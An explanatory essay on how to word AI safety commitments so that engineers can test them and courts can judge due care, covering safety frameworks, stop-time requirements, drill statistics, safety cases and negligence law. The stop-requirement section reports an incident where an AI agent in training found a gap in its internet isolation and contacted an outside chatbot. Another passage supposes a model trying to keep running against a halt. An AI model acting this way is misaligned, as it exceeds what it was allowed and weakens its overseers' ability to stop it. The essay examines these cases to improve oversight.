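# Making AI safety commitments specific enough to guide engineers and support safe harbors

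## What engineers and courts each need from a safety commitment

A safety commitment in artificial intelligence is a developer's promise, or legal duty, to keep the harm from its systems within some limit. The limit is usually stated in words such as "safe", "acceptable" or "adequate". Engineers have to turn those words into things to build and tests to run before a system is released. Courts and regulators have to apply the same words later, often after someone has been harmed, to decide whether the developer took due care, meaning the care a reasonable company would have taken in the circumstances. Failing to take due care is negligence. Some laws and proposals also offer a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects a party from some liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions, so the wording of those conditions determines who is protected.

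### A "strong argument" and the questions it leaves open

Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, is a safety framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its AI models. One part covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes that a developer of such a system "should make a strong argument" that lone users and fairly small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

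This is less vague than it first looks, because it names the people to worry about, the two routes open to them and the kind of harm. Anthropic also lists what the argument will probably need, including restrictions on the model's behavior or quick detection of misuse, together with a case that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) cannot reliably defeat these measures for long. The list also includes precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates.

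An engineer who had to meet this commitment would still need to know whether "more likely" means more likely than with a search engine or than with a rival's model, and how big an increase is significant. They would also need to know how many hours skilled testers should spend attacking the safeguards, and how many jailbreaks the testers may find before the release has to wait. "Quickly" could mean a second or a week. Until someone specifies these things, no test result counts as a failure, and a team with a deadline can stop testing whenever it likes.

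A judge would first ask whether Anthropic promised anything at all. The sentence appears in a column of recommendations for the whole industry. In the column for its own plans, Anthropic says it expects to meet the recommended criteria continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. It also calls the whole policy voluntary. Even if the judge used the sentence as a standard, he or she would still have to settle who decides what counts as "strong." Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A court could hardly accept a defendant's judgment of itself as proof of due care. It would want an outside measure, such as what other developers do or what one more safeguard would have cost.

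Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance, in much detail, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold or which safeguards will then be enough. It deliberately asks for arguments instead, which keeps those choices open. It concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. To address this, it would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate, and it hopes the recommendations will become more specific over time.

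Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument about a different danger, misalignment, which is the possibility that models pursue harmful aims of their own. The chapter on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, most of them supported by further claims or evidence. It rates expected harm from known misalignment as "low". It considers severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely" and, if such misalignment did exist, considers catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Engineers can work on the evidence for each claim, but to judge the claims themselves, a reader has to know what probability each phrase stands for and what probability would have been too high.

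Anthropic can write more checkable targets when the subject allows it. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a February 2026 goal for classifier guards, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic was to have an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons guards that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. A report would compare the two sets of findings. Anthropic marked the goal complete on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April 20 to September 11.

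That goal has a deadline, a rival to beat and a way of scoring, so the team could have failed it. But it is not a safety requirement, because it concerns how well the company attacks its own safeguards, and a company could meet it while those safeguards were weak. The scoring in the report also required some judgment about whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". In its policy, Anthropic describes roadmap goals as public goals that it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments.

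### Hazard, risk and the level that counts as good enough

Safety engineers have established terms for what the "strong argument" sentence leaves out. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards in any industry, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That probability depends on how many people are exposed to the hazard, how often something triggers the harm, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm once it has been triggered.

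In the weapons case, the hazard is the model's ability to give expert help. Exposure would be how many people with bad intentions can reach the model, and the triggering event would be a successful jailbreak or theft of the model. Monitoring that catches the user in time is a chance to avoid the harm. This breaks "significantly more likely" into several smaller questions, some of which different teams can answer by measurement.

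Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. Some always remains, which is why ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They warn that the public tends to understand "safe" as "protected from all hazards", and they advise drafters to replace the word with the objective wherever they can, for example by writing "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering". The advice is useful because a laboratory can measure slip resistance, and a buyer who reads "slip resistant" will not expect the floor to protect against other hazards, such as fire.

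An acceptance criterion is the stated level at which a risk or test result is good enough. A hypothetical criterion for a classifier guard might be no more than one working jailbreak per thousand hours of expert attack. Testing can show whether a guard meets that limit, but not whether the limit is right. Under the ISO/IEC guide, the tolerable level of risk depends on society's current values, what is achievable, and cost, and drafters should revisit it when technology makes improvements affordable. Somebody therefore has to choose the level, and a developer that chooses its own has an obvious conflict of interest.

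When courts decide whether someone took due care, they weigh the cost of a precaution against the loss it could prevent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. Following industry practice is therefore evidence of due care, but not proof of it. Kierans and colleagues argue from this that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in the United States, since a court can consult them when deciding what practice was reasonable.

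The weight a court will give a safety commitment is uncertain until a judge rules. A safe harbor removes some of that uncertainty by setting the conditions for legal protection in advance, so engineers must be able to act on those conditions and judges must be able to check them later.

### Who writes the rules, and which have legal effect

Four kinds of document offer candidates for such conditions.

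Each developer writes its own safety framework and can revise it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says they became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Since January 1, 2026, California's law, SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic meets that requirement with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. The "strong argument" sentence is therefore outside the document Anthropic wrote to comply with the law. The voluntary policy also uses "catastrophic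 risk" in its plain meaning rather than the statute's.

**EU harmonised standards.** Harmonised standards translate the requirements of an EU law into technical specifications. Three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write them at the request of the European Commission. For the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is drafting the standards with experts from industry, academia and civil society. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"), and the authorities have to prove otherwise. The standards now in preparation concern high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, for instance in hiring or critical infrastructure. For general-purpose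 models, the kind that safety frameworks address, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which does not bring the presumption.

**ISO/IEC standards.** The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are made up of national standards bodies, whose experts write the standards in committees. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but a court may consider them even when they are voluntary. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation should set up a management system for its AI work. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new European standard instead. A company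 that fully follows ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore meet only some of the Act's requirements.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) is a voluntary standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles. SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in a system's specification or performance, even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as its makers built it and still miss a pedestrian in low sun. ISO describes the standard as a general argument framework with guidance on design, testing and operation, so carmakers too have to argue that their product is safe enough. AI models present a closely similar problem, since a model that helps a weapon-maker may also be working as built.

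### How specific a requirement has to be

The question for all four is how specific a requirement must be for compliance to show that a developer took due care. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53. Laws in New York and Illinois have followed the Californian model, so California's answer will matter there too.

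A very general requirement, like the "strong argument" discussed earlier, is too vague for any observation to contradict. Careful and careless developers can both claim to have met it, and whichever has better writers may look more careful. Good faith doesn't solve the problem. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence took assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the company that wrote the threshold has trouble telling whether a model has crossed it, an outsider reading the file years later will do no better.

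A safety commitment defined by a fixed, published test can be clear to both engineers and courts and still protect the developer of an unsafe system. Suppose a law gave a safe harbor to any developer whose guard blocked 99 percent of a published list of a thousand dangerous requests. Engineers would know what target to meet, and a judge could decide the case from the test results. But a developer could train the guard on the list, and an attacker could then get through with a request that isn't on it. The system would have passed the test, so the law would protect the developer against a claim by the person injured.

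Narrow rules can also make good work count as a violation. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months, and Anthropic later reported that it had finished one round three days late because the extra time produced better evaluations. The delay broke the letter of the policy, but it is hard to see it as a lack of care.

How detailed a rule can be depends partly on who knows the hazards. ISO/IEC tell drafters to decide early who will do the risk assessment. If the hazards are specific and known, a standards committee can assess them and then write requirements for a particular product. Otherwise, each manufacturer assesses the hazards it identifies in its own product. Many of the hazards of AI models are still in dispute, so more of the assessment falls to the manufacturer, whose care a court may later have to judge.

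## How a broad principle becomes a testable requirement

A common promise about AI is that people can always stop the system. Nobody can test this promise as it stands because it doesn't specify who may give the order, what counts as stopping, or how long stopping may take.

### Whether professionals act on a principle alone

The easiest option is to publish the principle and leave the details to the engineers' training and conscience. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested something close to this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics to guide ethical decisions in computing. The researchers recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.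 All imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. A random half (34 students and 56 professionals) learned only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other 29 students and 49 professionals learned that the backbone was the ACM code, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text.

Everyone then read 11 scenarios in random order and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Among both students and professionals, the answers of those who had seen the code did not differ significantly on any scenario from the answers of those who had not. In one scenario, participants could download company data to a personal drive to keep working at home. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to, as did six of the 56 who had not.

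The experiment compared a brief appeal to ethics with a long one, because the control group had also heard about strong ethical standards. It measured intentions, not conduct, and its groups were small enough that it could have missed a modest effect. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, though others found no difference. Nobody in this study received a specific requirement, so the result can't show that specific requirements work better, but it does give a reason not to count a published principle as a safeguard.

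### Rules fixed in advance and standards judged afterwards

If the engineers' conscience is not enough, somebody with authority has to supply the details, and can do so before or after the event. Lawyers call a legal command a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if a court or regulator settles it afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. (A technical standard such as ISO 21448 is closer to a rule in this sense, since a committee writes its requirements in advance.)

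In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules cost more to write because lawmakers have to work out in advance what people should do. Standards cost more to use because everyone affected has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to work out what the standard requires in each case. Rules are therefore the better choice when similar situations come up often. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

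A large developer starts and stops many similar computing jobs every day, so a rule about stopping them would be worth writing. Developers decide less often whether a new model is safe enough to release, and the facts differ each time, which favors a standard. For catastrophic risks, however, waiting for a court to interpret the standard is dangerous, because the court would explain what the developer should have done only after the catastrophe.

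Kaplow separates how detailed a requirement is from when its content is decided. A rule set in advance can be a single number or a long schedule with a different number for each kind of job, and a court judging afterwards can draw equally coarse or fine distinctions. Simple rules are easy to follow but fit some cases badly. A 35-second limit for stopping a model would be needlessly strict for one that sorts text files on an isolated machine, and perhaps far too loose for one that can operate a power grid.

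### Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based requirements

A rule-writer also has to decide whether to specify the equipment, the result or the way the company organises its work. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer drew this distinction in a 2003 article on management-based regulation. The promise about stopping could take any of the three forms.

A prescriptive requirement names the measure to use. Here, it might require every job to request model output through a central switch, which refuses any job on a stop list. An inspector can check this by looking at the system. This kind of requirement works well when the regulator knows which measure is effective and the companies are similar enough for one measure to suit them all. It works badly when the technology is changing, because companies may have to keep an old measure after someone has invented a better one.

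Under a performance-based requirement, a system would have to stop producing output within a stated time of a halt order, but the developer could choose how. This suits companies that build their systems differently, provided that someone can measure the result at a reasonable cost.

Under a management-based requirement, the developer would have to write a stop procedure, put someone in charge of it, hold drills, keep records and revise the procedure after failures. Coglianese and Lazer thought the case for this form was strongest where companies differ widely and results are hard to measure, as in food safety. The weakness is that a company can keep complete records even if its stop procedure is slow.

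The forms can be combined. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that general AI standards can require risk management, documentation and families of tests, but cannot set limits that make sense in every sector. For example, a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would set these limits in additional documents for each sector. Where nobody yet knows the right limit, they suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm.

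### From "always" to 35 seconds

OpenAI has published a figure that makes the promise more specific. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes a central system, Control Room, that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains that OpenAI's monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identity number. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it does not. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate that delay.

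The 35-second figure describes OpenAI's equipment. It did not come from a study of how much harm a model could do in that time, so a regulator who adopted it as a limit would need a separate reason to think it short enough.

The figure also covers less than the promise. "The system" here means only research jobs, since OpenAI's public services run on different infrastructure with their own means of shutting down. "Stop" means only that model output ends, so a program that the model had already started on another machine might keep running. OpenAI has done more to address "always". Its *Control Room* says that output also stops if Control Room itself goes down.

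The biggest gap is when the clock starts. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes an incident on September 20, before OpenAI announced Control Room. An AI agent in training found a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A month earlier, OpenAI had told its teams in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to pause activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. A 35-second limit that runs from the halt order would not count any of this delay. The promise about stopping therefore needs at least one more requirement, a limit on the time between an alert and a decision.

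A requirement that a team could clearly pass or fail has nine elements. In the table, the limit and the kind of system come from OpenAI, and the other entries are hypothetical.

| Element | Entry for the stop requirement |
|---|---|
| System covered | All research jobs that use the company's most capable models |
| Condition | At any hour, under full load, and during a network fault |
| Metric | Time from the halt order to the job's last model output |
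| Limit | 35 seconds |
| Test method | Unannounced halts of randomly chosen running jobs, timed from server logs |
| Statistical confidence | 95% confidence that fewer than 1 halt in 100 exceeds the limit |
| Retest trigger | Any change to the permission software or the computing cluster, and otherwise every year |
| Responsible person | The head of research infrastructure, who signs the results |
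| Consequence of failure | No new training run starts until the team has fixed the cause and repeated the drills |

An engineer would probably think of the metric and the limit without help. A team under pressure is more likely to leave out the condition or the consequence. It could then hold its drills on a quiet Sunday, or fail a drill without having to do anything about it. Bisconti and Galisai want developers to write down in advance which system changes will trigger a new evaluation. This matters in a later lawsuit because a developer that decides after each change whether to retest can always argue that the change was too small.

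### How many drills are enough

The entry for statistical confidence determines how much testing the team has to do. Suppose each drill fails with probability p, independently of the others. Then the probability that n drills in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n.

Now let p be the failure rate that the team wants to rule out, say 1%. If the true rate were 1% or worse, a clean run of n drills would have a probability of at most (1 − p)^n. To claim a confidence of c, the team needs enough drills to make such a lucky run rarer than 1 − c:

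(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − c

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest number of drills:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For c = 0.95 and p = 0.01, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the team needs 299 drills without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. At 95% confidence, the number of drills needed is approximately 3 divided by p.

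The confidence level describes the test procedure: a system that fails 1% of the time or more would pass all 299 drills at most one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that this particular system fails less than 1% of the time, which would also depend on what the team knew about the system beforehand.

Thirty clean drills rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%, and a company that held one drill a month would need almost 25 years to reach 299. But an automated script that halted ten jobs a day would reach 2,995 in about ten months. Makers of automated cars use similar statistics to set targets for test driving, where each trial costs far more.

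The plan also has to cover what happens after a failure. The same claim about a 1% rate requires 299 drills with no failures, or 473 if the team allows one. If the team repairs the fault, it should restart the count from zero, because the earlier drills tested a different system.

These numbers apply only to halts that resemble the drills. If the team ran all 299 drills under normal load, it has learned almost nothing about network faults, and it would need another 299 drills with a network fault to make the same claim about those. If the script halts only small, unimportant jobs, the results may not hold for the largest training runs. The calculation also treats failures as chance events, but a model trying to keep running might succeed in a situation that no drill had covered.

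### When the measure becomes the target

A precise limit can lead people to work toward the number and neglect what it stands for, like the developer that trains its guard on a published list of dangerous requests. Economists call this Goodhart's law. McNamara and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which certain diesel cars met a precise numerical limit in every test because their software detected official inspections and reduced pollution to a legal level only while they lasted. By 2018 the fraud had cost the company $30 billion, and one estimate attributed 59 early deaths in the United States to the extra emissions.

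A developer could game the 35 seconds without committing fraud. It could require two managers to approve each halt and start the clock only after the second signature. It could also count a job as stopped even if another program restarted it a minute later under a new job number. Better drafting would close both gaps, but someone would have to think of them first.

A limit can also become outdated even when everyone follows it honestly. OpenAI has described running 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. In 35 seconds, that group does about 97 hours of one agent's work, so a limit that was strict for a single agent may be too loose for the group. Tests of what models can do have a related flaw. According to Bisconti and Galisai, they often reward superficial pattern matching, and performance can fall sharply when the test data change slightly.

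Some limits are too strict to test directly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a risk is unacceptable if the system's yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. By the formula above, showing a lower rate at 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. A developer can only support such a claim with indirect evidence.

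### Making the argument explicit in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases spread in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown that their systems were safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not encourage companies to assess their systems' safety comprehensively. With a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

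Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, followed by a review and a decision. For the promise about stopping, a developer might proceed like this:

1. Define the scope: research jobs on one computing cluster, with a particular version of the stop mechanism and no internet access. If any of these changes, the developer has to revise the case.
2. State the objective as an outcome: the probability that a research model seriously harms anyone outside the company before people stop it is below a published level. "We held the drills" would not do, because it describes the developer's activity and not the risk.
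3. Break the objective into claims that together imply it. Monitors notice dangerous behavior within 15 minutes, staff decide within another 30, and output ceases within 35 seconds of their order. In the roughly 46 minutes that this takes, a model without internet access cannot do serious harm.
4. Attach evidence to each claim. The drills support the 35 seconds, incident records support the times for noticing and deciding, and attempts by skilled testers to break the isolation support the claim about harm.
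5. Give the case to a reviewer who did not write it, and then to the people who decide whether the work may go ahead.

The 35-second figure is now one claim among several, and the developer has to explain why it is short enough. This makes the requirement harder to game, because a reviewer can reject successful drills if timing started too late or the jobs were too small. It also helps keep the evidence current, because a developer that moved from one agent to 10,000 would have to defend the claim about harm again, even if the stop mechanism had not changed.

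Two of the claims in this example would have been false on the day of the September incident, because the agent had found a way to reach the internet and the decision took two and a half hours instead of 30 minutes. OpenAI later added blocks in two independent layers. A reviewer would want to know whether testers had got past both, and what had changed in how staff handle alerts.

Someone still has to judge whether the argument in a safety case is good. Critics quoted by Buhl and colleagues warn that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult to write and just as difficult to review. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they make systems safer. They are harder to write for AI because nobody yet knows how to establish reliably that much more capable systems are safe. OpenAI's *Towards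 safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

For a court, "a convincing safety case" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a developer has met it. The individual claims in the safety case are easier to check. A judge with the server logs can establish whether 299 halts took place, under what conditions, and how long each took. But the judge would have to hear from experts to decide whether 46 minutes is short enough.

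## When following a standard counts as evidence of due care

The question of whether 46 minutes is short enough would most likely reach a court in a negligence lawsuit. In the United States, someone who sues for negligence has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused them a kind of harm the law compensates. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone owes reasonable care to the people they foreseeably put at risk, so AI developers already have this duty without any AI-specific law. Standards matter mainly to breach, because a developer that followed one will cite it as evidence of care.

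### The Hand formula and unknown probabilities

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave the barge unattended in New York Harbor, where it drifted off and sank. He compared the burden of taking a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually read P as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

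Suppose there is a 4% chance each year that one of a developer's AI agents breaks into another company's computers and does $200 million of damage. A second monitoring system would lower that chance to 1% and cost $3 million a year. It would save an expected 0.03 × $200 million, or $6 million a year, which is more than it costs, so a developer that goes without it is negligent. If the monitor lowered the chance only to 3%, it would save an expected $2 million a year, and going without it would be reasonable. The expected savings exceed the cost only if the monitor lowers the chance by more than 1.5 percentage points.

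For a catastrophe that costs $100 billion, the same monitor is worth its price if it lowers the yearly probability by more than 3 in 100,000. One expert might put the reduction at 1 in 1,000, which is worth $100 million a year, and another at 1 in 10 million, which is worth $10,000. Experience can't settle the disagreement because, by the formula used earlier for the stop drills, it would take about 100,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly probability is below 3 in 100,000. The developer's calculation may also differ from the court's because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. A developer worth $10 billion could lose at most $10 billion, a tenth of the harm in this example.

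Judges and juries rarely multiply figures like these. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by judges, lawyers and professors, treats likelihood, severity and burden as the main factors to weigh. When nobody knows the likelihood, lawyers tend to argue about things they can observe, such as what other developers do or what a standard recommends.

### Custom, breach and compliance

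Hand also wrote the 1932 tugboat decision mentioned earlier, *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. Hand thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts should have the last word.

The *Restatement* takes the same position on industry custom in section 13. It adds that departing from a custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, though not proof of it.

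Breaking a safety statute is more serious. Under section 14, a company that does so without an excuse is negligent if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. The jury then does not weigh costs against risks. Some states, however, treat the breach only as evidence of negligence. The excuses in section 15 include a reasonable attempt to comply and statutory requirements that were presented confusingly. If an AI statute were vague, injured people would struggle to prove a breach, and even if they proved one, the developer could plead confusion as an excuse.

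Under section 16, complying with a statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that a reasonable company would have taken a further precaution, unless that precaution would itself have broken a statute. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, complying with a federal safety standard likewise does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions, so a carmaker can meet every federal standard and still lose a lawsuit over an unsafe design.

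Van der Merwe and colleagues describe compliance with regulation as generally necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. A standard therefore helps an injured person who can prove a breach more than it helps a developer who can prove compliance.

### What a legislature can give instead

A legislature that wants to reward compliance can choose among several legal effects, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

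| Effect of compliance | Who has to prove what | Can a compliant developer still lose? |
|---|---|---|
| Some evidence | The injured person proves carelessness, and the jury weighs compliance against it | Yes, if the jury thinks reasonable care called for more |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer proves compliance, and the injured person then has to overcome the presumption | Yes, but the injured person has more to prove |
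| Affirmative defence | The developer proves that it met every condition of the defence | Not on the claims that the defence covers |
| Bar on the claim | A judge decides whether the law blocks the claim | No, and the court never examines how careful it was |

A rebuttable presumption is something the law takes as true until the other side proves otherwise. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question. The injured person can rebut this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the regulator.

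An affirmative defence lets a defendant escape liability by proving certain facts. Ohio, for example, gives one to companies that follow recognised cybersecurity standards and then suffer a data breach. An affirmative defence can be harder to obtain than a presumption, but it protects a developer more, because once the developer proves it, the developer wins even if the injured person has good evidence of carelessness.

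A badly written standard can do more harm when compliance with it carries more legal weight. If compliance is only some evidence of due care, the injured person's expert can tell the jury that the standard was vague or out of date, and the jury can give compliance less weight. If compliance is a complete defence or bars the claim, that testimony may not matter, so the people who write the conditions have to get them right in advance.

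### General rules for a pacemaker, specific ones for a catheter

The best-known American cases on specificity concern two Medtronic products. In 1987, Lora Lohr received a Medtronic pacemaker. It failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. She and her husband sued in Florida for negligence and under strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. Medtronic relied on a clause in a 1976 federal statute that bars states from imposing any safety requirement on a medical device "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements. Lawyers call this effect of federal law pre-emption.

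The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed the lead onto the market after a short review, which found it "substantially equivalent" to devices already on sale. The agency told Medtronic that this finding was not an endorsement of the lead's safety. Such reviews took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full premarket approval. Medtronic also had to follow federal rules on labels and manufacturing that applied to almost all devices. The manufacturing rules were less than ten pages long and required an "adequate organizational structure" and, where it mattered to safety, staff who were "clean, healthy, and suitably attired".

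The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), allowed all the Lohrs' claims to go ahead. All the justices agreed that the FDA had not required any particular design, since it had only compared the pacemaker lead with older ones. By five votes to four, they also held that the labelling and manufacturing rules were too general to displace state law. The majority contrasted these rules with a case in which the government had weighed the competing interests, reached a clear conclusion and imposed it through a specific mandate. Justice Breyer gave the example of a federal rule requiring a 2-inch wire in a hearing aid, which would prevent a jury from holding a manufacturer liable for failing to use a 1-inch wire.

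Federal judges had blocked many such claims before 1996, and some lawyers expected them to keep doing so. Sayler and Thomas, in *Post-Decision Diagnosis*, read *Lohr* as limited to its facts, which involved a device that had not gone through rigorous approval.

Charles Riegel's case involved a Medtronic balloon catheter that burst in his coronary artery when his doctor inflated it in 1996. He went on life support and had emergency bypass surgery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval two years earlier. To get this approval, a manufacturer submits an application, typically several volumes long, with all known safety studies, a full description of the device and its manufacture, and the proposed label. The FDA weighs the device's probable benefits against its risks. After approval, the manufacturer needs permission to make any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

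In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the FDA's approval had imposed requirements specific to the catheter, and that the Riegels' claims would add to them. Justice Scalia argued that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, so it is badly placed to second-guess how the FDA weighed risks against benefits. Justice Ginsburg dissented, quoting a former FDA chief counsel's warning that even the most thorough regulation may miss a problem with a device, and that blocking all such claims would remove a significant layer of protection.

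The ruling left room for people to sue a manufacturer that breaks the FDA's rules. But barring a claim protects a company without establishing that it took due care, and no court decided whether Medtronic had designed the catheter carefully. Medtronic might have won a trial anyway, because the doctor had used the catheter at 10 atmospheres of pressure, above the limit of 8, on a patient for whom the label advised against it.

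### How much specificity explains

The catheter was subject to more detailed requirements than the pacemaker lead, but its FDA review was also deeper and the result more binding, so the two cases cannot show which of these differences protected the manufacturer. The FDA had reviewed both devices individually. In *Riegel*, the justices acknowledged that a finding of substantial equivalence, which the lead had received, is specific to a device, but explained that it is an exemption from safety review. Premarket approval, which the catheter had received, is itself a safety review and binds the manufacturer to the approved design.

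The FDA's test for approval was "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which is about as vague as Anthropic's "strong argument". The detail came from Medtronic's own application, which the FDA examined and made binding. A vague legal test can evidently lead to strong protection if an outside authority applies it to one product and holds the company to what it approved.

Two Supreme Court decisions about cars help to separate the factors, because regulators wrote the rules for all carmakers and did not review individual models. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the rule let carmakers choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices. Despite the clause preserving common-law liability, the Court blocked a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had a driver's airbag, because regulators had deliberately wanted a mix of devices. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a later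 version of the rule let carmakers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for some rear seats. The Court allowed a claim over a lap belt because preserving that choice had not been an important aim of the regulators.

The belt rule was about as specific as the airbag rule, so specificity alone does not explain the results. *Geier* also shows that a company can receive protection without an individual review. *Lohr* gives a more consistent explanation, that companies receive protection when the government has weighed the competing interests and settled the matter. Specific wording helps a court see that this has happened but doesn't prove it, because a committee can write a precise number without considering what would be sacrificed by choosing it.

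These cases are about the division of power between the federal government and the states, so they offer only an analogy for a law that defines due care. Current AI safety frameworks are closer to the pacemaker's manufacturing rules than to the catheter's approval, because developers write their own and California's SB 53 does not require a regulator to approve them. Under the catheter approach, a regulator would have to approve a particular AI model with particular safeguards, and then approve every change that affected safety.

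That would be a lot of work for products that change every few months. In 2005, the FDA granted premarket approval to 32 devices and cleared 3,148 as substantially equivalent to older ones. An understaffed AI regulator might also mostly compare new models with their predecessors, which would be a poor basis for protecting developers from lawsuits.

### Compliance under the EU's Product Liability Directive

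Evidence of due care is of little use where liability is strict. American courts apply strict liability to some claims about defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, though they rarely add new activities to the list. Lawyers are reconsidering strict liability because of AI agents. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders.

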